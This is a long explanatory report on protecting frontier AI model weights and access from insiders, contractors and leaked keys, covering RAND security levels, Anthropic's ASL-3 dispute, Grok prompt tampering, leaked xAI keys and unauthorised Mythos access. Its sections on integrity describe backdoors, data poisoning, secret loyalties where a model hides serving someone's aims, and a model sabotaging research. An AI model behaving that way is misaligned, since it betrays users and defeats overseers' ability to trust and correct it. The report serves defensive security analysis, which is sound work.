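RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It defined five security levels, each describing a system that could probably stop the matching class of attacker.

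| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Least privilege, a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, records of all sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by several people, software that makes copying harder |
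| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection against teams that tailor an attack to one company |

RAND meant these levels as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard. The ratings behind them came from experts, who agreed more about what weak attackers could do than about what states could. RAND suspected that it had underestimated the threat, because many attacks by states never become public.

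The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but protection against them begins only at SL3. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest dangers to a system that meets SL2, so a company could follow standard industry practice thoroughly and still be open to theft by an employee like Ding.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, narrower access

RAND first advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A company may have separate copies for training, research, internal deployment, public service and installation on customers' machines, and the weights are only as safe as the least protected copy. Mistral, for example, had put a copy where its own security team could not protect it.

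The company should next reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, then harden the interfaces, which are the programs those people use to work with the weights. A researcher might run experiments without receiving the weights file by sending tasks to a program that reads the weights, runs the model and returns only the result. The program should offer simple functions, contain as little outside code as possible and record how people use it.

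This works well for people who only need to run a model or train it further. It probably burdens those who study the model's internal workings more, because their work may involve reading large parts of the weights. RAND also advised companies at SL3 to avoid ways of using a model that bypass monitoring or other constraints. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the unfiltered internal endpoints that staff rely on.

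### How the risk grows with headcount

Nevo used a simple calculation to explain the advice to let fewer people read the weights. Suppose 50 employees can read them, and a chief executive is 98% confident that any given one won't leak them. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

A lower estimate of individual risk gives the same pattern for larger groups. Assume that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through a bribe, a threat or a stolen account. If *n* is the number of people and *p* is each person's risk, then:

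Chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the company requires two people to approve any copying of weights, a thief needs at least two of them. To find the chance of that, subtract the chance of exactly one compromise as well:

Chance of at least two compromises = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If 100 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that none of them is compromised is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%. That leaves a 9.5% chance of at least one compromise. The chance of exactly one is about 9.1%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%.

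| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Two-person approval reduces the risk by a factor of about 20 when 100 people have access, but by a factor of only 2.4 when 1,000 do, so a company can't rely on it as a substitute for reducing the number of people with access. The count should also include service accounts that can read the weights.

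The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration. The CERT studies cannot provide a real one, because they record known incidents but not the number of trustworthy employees per culprit. The combined risk depends heavily on the figure chosen. For 50 people, a risk of 0.1% each gives a combined risk of about 5%, while 2% each gives about 64%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally risky. If risk varies, the effect of removing access depends on who loses it as well as how many people do. For example, if ten of the 1,000 people each have a 5% risk, perhaps because they are administrators whom thieves target, and the other 990 each have a 0.05% risk, the chance of at least one compromise is still about 63.5%. Removing access from all 990 lower-risk people would reduce that chance only to 40%.

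A more serious problem is the assumption that the risks are independent. Colleagues use the same login system, and the same caller can trick several of them, as happened at Twitter in 2020. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that one attack compromises many accounts together. For 100 people, the chance of at least two compromises then rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If the second person approves by habit, a thief needs to compromise only one employee, so the middle column of the table applies again.

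The calculation is too pessimistic in other ways. It leaves out detection, although a company may close a stolen account before the thief reaches the weights, or block the transfer. A thief also needs both compromised people to be able to approve the same request at the same time, so two-person approval may still work if the thief holds one account in January and a different one in November. But the risk builds up over time. For 100 people under the original assumptions, the chance of at least one compromise within five years is about 39%.

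### Protecting what people know

A narrow interface would not have protected the discussions in OpenAI's staff forum or the designs that Ding copied. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

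Such insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee can accidentally reveal some of them in a short conversation or conference talk, without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human methods as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

They mainly propose compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. They define five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

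The two lowest levels mostly require ordinary good practice, and the third adds a formal programme against insider threats. The top two would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in their summary that these levels could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help. Researchers have to know an idea to improve it, so limiting what each of them knows is likely to slow them down more than restricting access to a file would.

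Stricter vetting also has legal limits and drawbacks. According to The Star, federal and Californian law prevents OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI research. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the "best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

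In 2024 RAND judged that if AI advanced quickly, protecting weights adequately would take far more investment than companies appeared to be planning at the time. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels. This suggests some progress, but the claim is tentative and concerns the levels that protect least against insiders. SL3 calls for continuous monitoring of sensitive uses of the weights, and Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff still had gaps in August 2026.

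## 2023 to 2025: company safety frameworks and the insiders they left out

RAND could only give advice, but AI companies made their own promises about guarding weights in their safety policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. These policies describe the protections a company intends to have by the time a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

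All three companies said they would limit who could access the weights of a dangerous model, but they said much less about the staff who would still have access.

### What the three companies promised

In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might have to restrict a model's weights to a named list of people, with strict approval, if the model neared the "high" risk level. It said it might also run the model only in restricted environments. In April 2025 the company revised the framework and tied its security controls to two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

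Google DeepMind began with its own set of security levels. One level would have changed the company's internal tools so that nobody could access the raw weights on their own, except for core research and product work. That exception probably covered many of the people who used the weights most. In February 2025 the company switched to RAND's levels and recommended one for each dangerous ability. For a model that could significantly help with a chemical or biological attack, it recommended roughly SL2, which offers little protection against insiders. It recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

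Anthropic described the daily handling of weights in more detail in non-binding plans it published in October 2024, which its page of policy updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It intended to end standing high-level access to weights. An employee who needed access would use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders.

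### Which thieves Anthropic's standard covers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied these stricter rules as a precaution and had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

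ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which deals with misuse, and a security standard, which deals with theft. The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover attacks by state programmes that single out Anthropic, or attacks by about ten other groups with comparable resources.

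Among employees, Anthropic promised protection only against basic insiders, whom a footnote defines as people with neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights. This excludes the employees with the most access. The footnote calls them sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

This definition classifies insiders as sophisticated or basic by their access rather than their skill, so a careless engineer who can ask for an hour's access counts as sophisticated and an expert hacker in the sales department counts as basic. Engineers with standing access also fall into the same category as those who have to ask each time, although Anthropic considered that difference important in its own plans.

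| Who might steal the weights | Does the May 2025 standard cover them? |
|---|---|
| A criminal group | Yes |
| An employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes, as a basic insider |
| An employee who can request temporary access | No |
| An employee with standing access | No |
| Any employee working for a foreign state | No |
| Someone at a cloud company that runs the model | The footnote does not mention them |

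Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the standard, and called the change a minor revision. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving some insiders out. For weapons risks, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a reliable universal jailbreak than through theft. It judged that the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For models that can do AI research, the company feared that the model itself would sabotage its work, and it thought theft was mostly irrelevant.

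The first reason has some merit, since anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web forum. But leaked weights can spread the same way, as LLaMA's did. Anthropic can also train its filters against a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it has no similar remedy for stolen weights. Its own ASL-3 report describes theft as a route to the "persistent and unfettered access" that a weapon-maker would need. The second reason doesn't account for competitors, who would have an obvious motive to steal a model that speeds up AI research.

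The exclusion also fits poorly with the rest of the list, which puts criminal groups in scope. Criminals commonly get into a company by taking over an employee's account. To stop a criminal who is using an engineer's account, Anthropic needs much the same defences that would stop the engineer.

### The controls Anthropic put in place

In practice, Anthropic's controls restrict the people the standard leaves out. The company implemented its plan for access to weights as two-party control, and permission now expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account less useful. Legitimate access has also become rarer, so the security team has fewer sessions to watch.

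Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the secure environments where it keeps model weights, so that copying a very large file would take long enough for someone to notice. It considered this control more experimental, and the limits were still preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected them eventually to make theft very difficult even for an attacker already deep in its systems. It also found that setting them up forced staff to work out what data was leaving and why.

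Anthropic's work laptops run only approved software. Changes to the code behind weights and security systems need a digital signature, and some need extra reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes so that these requirements do not slow engineers down too much. The company counted more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% it expected the standard to require.

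Two-party approval probably deters most engineers from stealing weights, but the standard did not require Anthropic to show that this control would stop a determined one. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The first item on Anthropic's list of further security work was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". So the new system had exceptions from the start. The company did not say how many there were or who had them.

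The deployment standard lets Anthropic give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, give equivalent assurance. The setting that turned off both the biological-weapons filters and the recording of suspicious exchanges for Anthropic's contractors dates from the same month as the standard. It appears not to have met that condition, unless Anthropic had a substitute it has not described.

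### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights appear to be in many of those companies' data centres. In a November 2025 LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum, argued that this put the company in breach of its own policy.

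Anthropic's standard covers attacks by corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that such a team at one of the three cloud companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical control of a machine running Claude. Data on a machine is extremely hard to protect from someone who physically controls it, so Anthropic was probably not protected against such a team.

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this, but only about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised more than it was doing, though he did not find its choice especially reckless.

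Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the scenario was out of scope because of the May 14 amendment. Like CISA, he counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, which could include someone at a partner company. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

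Habryka thought this reading of "insiders" was too broad. He and the people he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors as well. He estimated that on Karnofsky's reading the policy would leave out 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would expect it to leave out 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

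But the footnote concerns access to systems that process weights, and a data-centre manager can have that access without permission to open the weight files. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still did not know why the policy referred to systems that process them.

This changed what they disagreed about. Karnofsky now held that the standard covered attacks by partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details and the decision was not his.

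The wording favours Habryka's view that partners' staff are not Anthropic's insiders. The policy attaches its definition to the phrase "internal employees" and covers partners' data centres in a separate clause. The ASL-3 report also requires partners to have their own insider-threat protections, along with access logs, code review by several people and approval before anyone deploys a model. These requirements would be odd if Anthropic counted partners' staff as its own insiders.

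Being right about the wording does not prove a breach, which also depends on whether the cloud companies' controls would stop their own staff. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that attackers with physical control of hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. He added that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to promise security against such attackers.

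Outsiders cannot settle this because they do not know how many people at each company can reach the machines, what Anthropic's contracts require, or how the data centres supervise physical access. Anthropic said that outside auditors had reviewed its early plans for ASL-3 and made important suggestions, but its report does not include them.

### The 2026 policy

Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the disputed definition. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic says that specific lists of required controls had proved too rigid for planning how to protect future models.

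Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Its policy describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the specifics to change. The policy no longer specifies which current employees the weights must be protected from.

The policy is much stricter about models that could automate AI research. These models should give no significant help in causing a catastrophe, even to malicious insiders with the highest level of access. Anthropic expects this to require rules for the internal use of models, and controls or monitoring strong enough to stop staff and contractors from bypassing those rules. The restrictions would apply to the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Developers would also have to account for internal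 tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for people who modify a model without permission.

Anthropic recommends industry-wide protection against the same insiders it excluded in 2025, but says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. The recommendation would apply once models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI had dramatically accelerated progress in AI. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

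Anthropic has not committed itself because, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others carried on. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it is less convincing about insiders, because a company can stop its chief executive from overriding safeguards without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The company would lose some speed and convenience, but it would also be harder to steal from.

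*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a comment in which Habryka called the old text "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. Even if its detailed promise was impossible to keep, the old text gave critics more to check on this point than the 2026 policy does.

### Two changes to Grok

The disputes about ASL-3 concern people who might copy a model. An employee can also do harm by changing the model the public is using, as happened at Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025.

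In February, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found a line in its instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line after users pointed it out.

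On May 14, the day Anthropic's amendment took effect, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or explain how one person had been able to do this.

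xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review. It also said it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Babuschkin's explanation in February was mostly about the employee. But if a new recruit can change a live product's instructions without asking anyone, the company has a problem with permissions, regardless of where the recruit worked before. By May xAI had a review process, but the system would evidently accept a change that had not been reviewed. The checks xAI promised addressed this problem more directly than anything Babuschkin had said in February.

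Publishing the instructions was also a sensible remedy, since users had noticed both changes. But it works only if the published text matches what the live bot uses, and users cannot check that themselves.

Neither change required anyone to read Grok's weights, and nothing left the company, so two-party control over the weights and limits on outgoing data would have made no difference.

### Why rights to change a model need their own controls

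Instructions are the easiest part of a model to change and to correct. Changes made during training are harder to find. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "integrity" to mean a system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. They argue that it has received much less attention than secrecy, for which RAND had at least provided a framework.

They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve somebody else's interests. A subverted model might have a political slant, or a backdoor, which lets it behave normally until it meets a particular signal. The most serious possibility is a secret loyalty, where the model would pursue someone's aims on its own initiative and hide that it was doing so. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, and testers can find a consistent slant by asking enough political questions.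 They may miss a backdoor entirely because they don't know the signal.

The size of the weights helps protect them from theft but not from tampering, because a tamperer may need to add very little. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger models did not need more documents than the smaller ones.

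The right to read a model's weights and the right to change how it behaves can also belong to different people. The narrow interfaces that RAND recommended protect well against theft, but a researcher who can train the model further through such an interface can change how it behaves without seeing the weights. The people who choose training data, write instructions or decide which answers earn a reward can also influence a model, and a list of those who can read the weights may include none of them.

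Under two-person approval, the second person needs to judge whether an engineer's request to read the weights has a good reason and a short time limit. If the engineer wants to change the model, the second person has to judge the change itself. A person can review a few lines of instructions but not millions of training examples, and some tampering does not look suspicious even up close. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to remove the harmful examples even with exact knowledge of how the tampering worked.

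Tampering gives the defender one advantage, because the company still has the altered model as evidence. If someone swaps or edits the weights, engineers can compare them with an earlier copy, if they kept and signed one. A signature is a short code calculated from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking signatures at each stage of development. They also recommend recording where all the data came from, testing the finished model for hidden behaviour and monitoring it in use, because signatures don't help if harmful data went in before the first signed copy. They want logs that nobody can edit, because a person who can change both a model and its records can hide what they did.

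Executives are a particular problem because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the training systems and attract less notice. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system. For a model, one team might prepare the training data, another approve it and a third release the result. This protects against executives only if they cannot replace the approving team or order it to agree.

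There is little evidence that insiders have done this, and no company has publicly reported an employee giving a model a secret loyalty. The real case that Banerjee and Aarne describe involved an outsider, a security researcher who planted text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, and note that a state may recruit an insider. Both changes to Grok were crude enough for ordinary users to spot, but more careful changes would have been much harder to notice.

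Anthropic has begun to treat malicious modification of model weights as seriously as theft, at least in a June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI that puts both in the same category of critical incident (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low.

For a time the company also checked a sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that these checks had found nothing its existing reviews were missing, so it had stopped doing them routinely. This result is better evidence against accidental problems than against deliberate ones, because a competent insider would choose data that looked harmless to a reviewer. More broadly, Anthropic plans to keep central records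 of all critical work on its models and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Its target is January 1, 2027, though it describes its roadmap goals as subject to change.

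## 2025 to April 2026: unreleased models reached through leaked keys and a contractor

Anyone with a working login can use an unreleased model without copying its weights or changing it. In 2025 two people accidentally published keys to xAI's private models. In April 2026 a small online group was using a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The group got access partly through one member's work for a contractor.

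### Two keys to xAI's private models

A program usually identifies itself to an AI service with an API key, a secret code that works like a username and password. Developers often keep the key in a file with their code and sometimes publish that file by mistake.

On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian, a security firm that scans public code for leaked secrets, found an xAI key on GitHub. The person who had posted it used an xAI email address, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) identified them as a member of xAI's technical staff. GitGuardian's system automatically emailed them a warning. The firm was sending hundreds of similar warnings at the time and did not investigate further.

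The key still worked at the end of April, when Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys drew attention to it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them unreleased. Some seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, so a stranger might have extracted those companies' secrets by questioning them. GitGuardian chose not to try this and reported the leak.

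xAI had not published a security contact in the standard place, so GitGuardian spent hours looking for an email address. It wrote to xAI on April 30, and twelve hours later xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding security flaws. A few hours after that, the code disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working, less than a day after the warning to the company but about two months after the warning to the employee.

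On July 13 Marko Elez published another xAI key in a piece of code. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting team, and had previously worked for several of Musk's companies. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Elez or somebody else removed the code after Caturegli emailed him, but KrebsOnSecurity and CPO Magazine reported that the key still worked the next day. Anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

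KrebsOnSecurity's July article describes the person behind the earlier leak as a DOGE employee too, but its May article and the email address that GitGuardian found both suggest that the person worked at xAI.

There is no public evidence that anyone misused either key, and neither gave access to weights. Caturegli saw the repeated leaks as a sign of negligence and a "broken security culture". GitGuardian, however, said the original mistake happens at every company. The mistake would have mattered far less if each key had worked for only one model and expired after a few days. xAI had about ten weeks after the first leak to limit its keys this way, yet Elez's key still gave access to dozens of models.

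### The Mythos Preview case

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers without security training had asked it to find serious flaws overnight and woken up to working attacks, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

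Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

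Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. An unnamed person gave Bloomberg the account and supported it with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and testing software for contract work evaluating the models. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

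The source said the group was curious about new models and did not want to cause damage. Its members built simple websites with Mythos and avoided requests about hacking, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. If this is true, it shows how monitoring for dangerous requests can miss an unauthorised user who asks only for harmless web pages. The company therefore also has to check who is using the model.

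Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

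The public does not know how many people used the model, whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked, or when the group lost its access. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this. The claim that the use was harmless comes from someone who feared reprisals and had good reason to play down what the group had done.

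The group apparently got access through a contractor that evaluated models, not through one of the companies Anthropic had chosen to defend critical software. A shorter list of Glasswing partners would therefore have made no difference. Limiting the contractor's staff to the models they were testing would have helped more, but their access was evidently broader.

The case was also embarrassing because the forum members had access to Mythos while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, still had no access (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026). The National Security Agency, however, was already using it.

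### What outsiders contribute

Anthropic could not easily have done the Glasswing partners' work for them, because the partners know their own software and have to decide which fixes are safe to release. Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

AI companies also need specialist skills that they may not have enough of in-house. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research checks whether models secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in testing models' hacking ability.

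Developers that hired such specialists would still need outside testers, because a developer has commercial reasons to finish testing quickly and may overlook problems in its own methods. An outside tester can check the developer's results by repeating its tests or trying a different method. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define sufficient access, so each company has to negotiate it with each tester.

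Testers can do some of their work through an ordinary account. But a tester who can only send requests and read the answers has time for only so many requests, and may misunderstand why the model behaved as it did. Access to the model's internals helps with both problems, but it also gives the tester more to steal or lose.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, proposed a way to manage this trade-off. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI companies and testing organisations. Google supported the project and, as an AI developer, has an interest in the result. The framework covers companies and independent researchers who test closed models,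 but not regulators or police.

Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send requests to the model and read its answers, but receives only basic documents. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model and may let the tester train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the company's internal records of how it built the model.

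They also divide access by what the tester can reach, because two people at the same level may create different risks. They rate a risk as high when the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. The table lists the risks rated high.

| What the tester can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
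| The model's internals, to change | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the job |
| Settings and instructions | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and networks | Access that outlasts the job |
| The computers that run the model | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the job |

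Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. Reading the model's answers is among the least dangerous, but it still carries some risk of theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues say need to be checked against real incidents.

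Under the framework, a company would first work out what a tester needs access to, then look up the risks that access creates and the protections against them. Some duties are the developer's alone, and the developer and tester share the rest.

| Risk | What the developer would do | What both would do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Keep weights in protected hardware that does not allow exports | Screen staff, record sessions, destroy data afterwards |
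| Rebuilding the model | Limit each connection to the agreed test, review patterns of requests | Agree not to collect answers for training another model |
| Bypassing safeguards | Confine further training to a sandbox | Set time limits and rules for disclosing flaws |
| Harmful use | Match access to the tester's clearance and task | Vet testers, agree a deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
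| Accidental exposure | Use tools that detect sensitive data leaving | Train staff, report incidents to each other |
| Stolen logins | Require hardware keys, apply least privilege | Assess the tester's security first, watch for unusual activity |
| Access that outlasts the job | Make logins expire automatically | Look for unused accounts, close access when work ends |

This scheme assigns no duty to the tester alone. It sensibly makes the developer responsible for the technical controls, because the developer owns the systems and can enforce a limit without relying on anyone's promise. The shared duties are vaguer. If a contractor's employee starts using an unfamiliar model at night, both organisations are supposed to notice, but each may assume the other is watching, so a contract would need to make one of them responsible.

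Hurel and colleagues identify tampering as a separate risk and rate it high for people who can change the model, but surprisingly, they list no controls specifically for it. Confining further training to a sandbox, which they list as a measure against bypassing safeguards, would help. The signed copies and permanent logs that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for a company's own staff would suit outside testers too.

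Most of these measures are ordinary computer security, and companies could have adopted them before RUSI listed them. They include the limits that would have made xAI's keys and the contractor's login less useful to strangers.

### The case for fewer outsiders

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every addition to the list made a leak more likely.

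The earlier calculation for employees with access to weights supports him. If 2,000 outsiders each have a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is about 86%. With 200 outsiders, it falls to 18%. A company that can do the same defensive work with a tenth of the people should do so.

But this is a poor argument for excluding independent testers, who are usually a small part of the total. If 20 of the 2,000 outsiders are testers, removing all of them would reduce the chance of a compromise only from 86.5% to 86.2%, and the company would lose its outside check.

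The comparison understates the risk from testers in one respect, because it counts everyone equally. Testers often get models without filters, and some can inspect or change the models' internals, so one compromised tester may do more harm than one compromised bank employee. Testers' own systems can also fail. An outside party's misconfigured test environment was behind the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, although Anthropic then planned to ask METR, another outside party, to review what had happened.

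Both problems are reasons to control testers' access better. A tester can work inside the developer's secure environment, with a login that covers one model and stops working when the test ends. This gives the tester less freedom, and the developer could interfere with the test or watch how the tester works, but it still preserves much more independence than having no outside test.

The need for testers will probably grow. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, because flaws in the safeguards become harder to find. It accepts that companies have good reasons to vet people and give some more access than others, but objects that each company makes its own rules, without published criteria or a way for rejected applicants to appeal. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access they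 have received.

On June 12 the US government went much further, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by suspending access for every customer. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the models, but defenders also lost access.

Restricting a model also protects people only until others have something similar. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model of the same class, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. A nine-week head start helps a company with hundreds of flaws to fix. A leak to a capable attacker would have been most harmful during that period, which is when the forum members gained access.

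Anthropic has since extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for its strongest models through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some approved security customers are exempt from the usual 30-day storage of conversations because they already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing, which they can keep for now while using Mythos 5.2. If one of their employees shared a login with an online forum, Anthropic would have no stored conversations of its own to search.

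## 2025 to May 2026: AI agents receive the access of staff

While AI companies were deciding which people could use their strongest models, they were also giving those models access to company systems. An agent that repairs software has to read the code, run it and sometimes change the machines it runs on, so it needs much the same access rights as the engineer who would otherwise do the job.

### From suggested code to running systems

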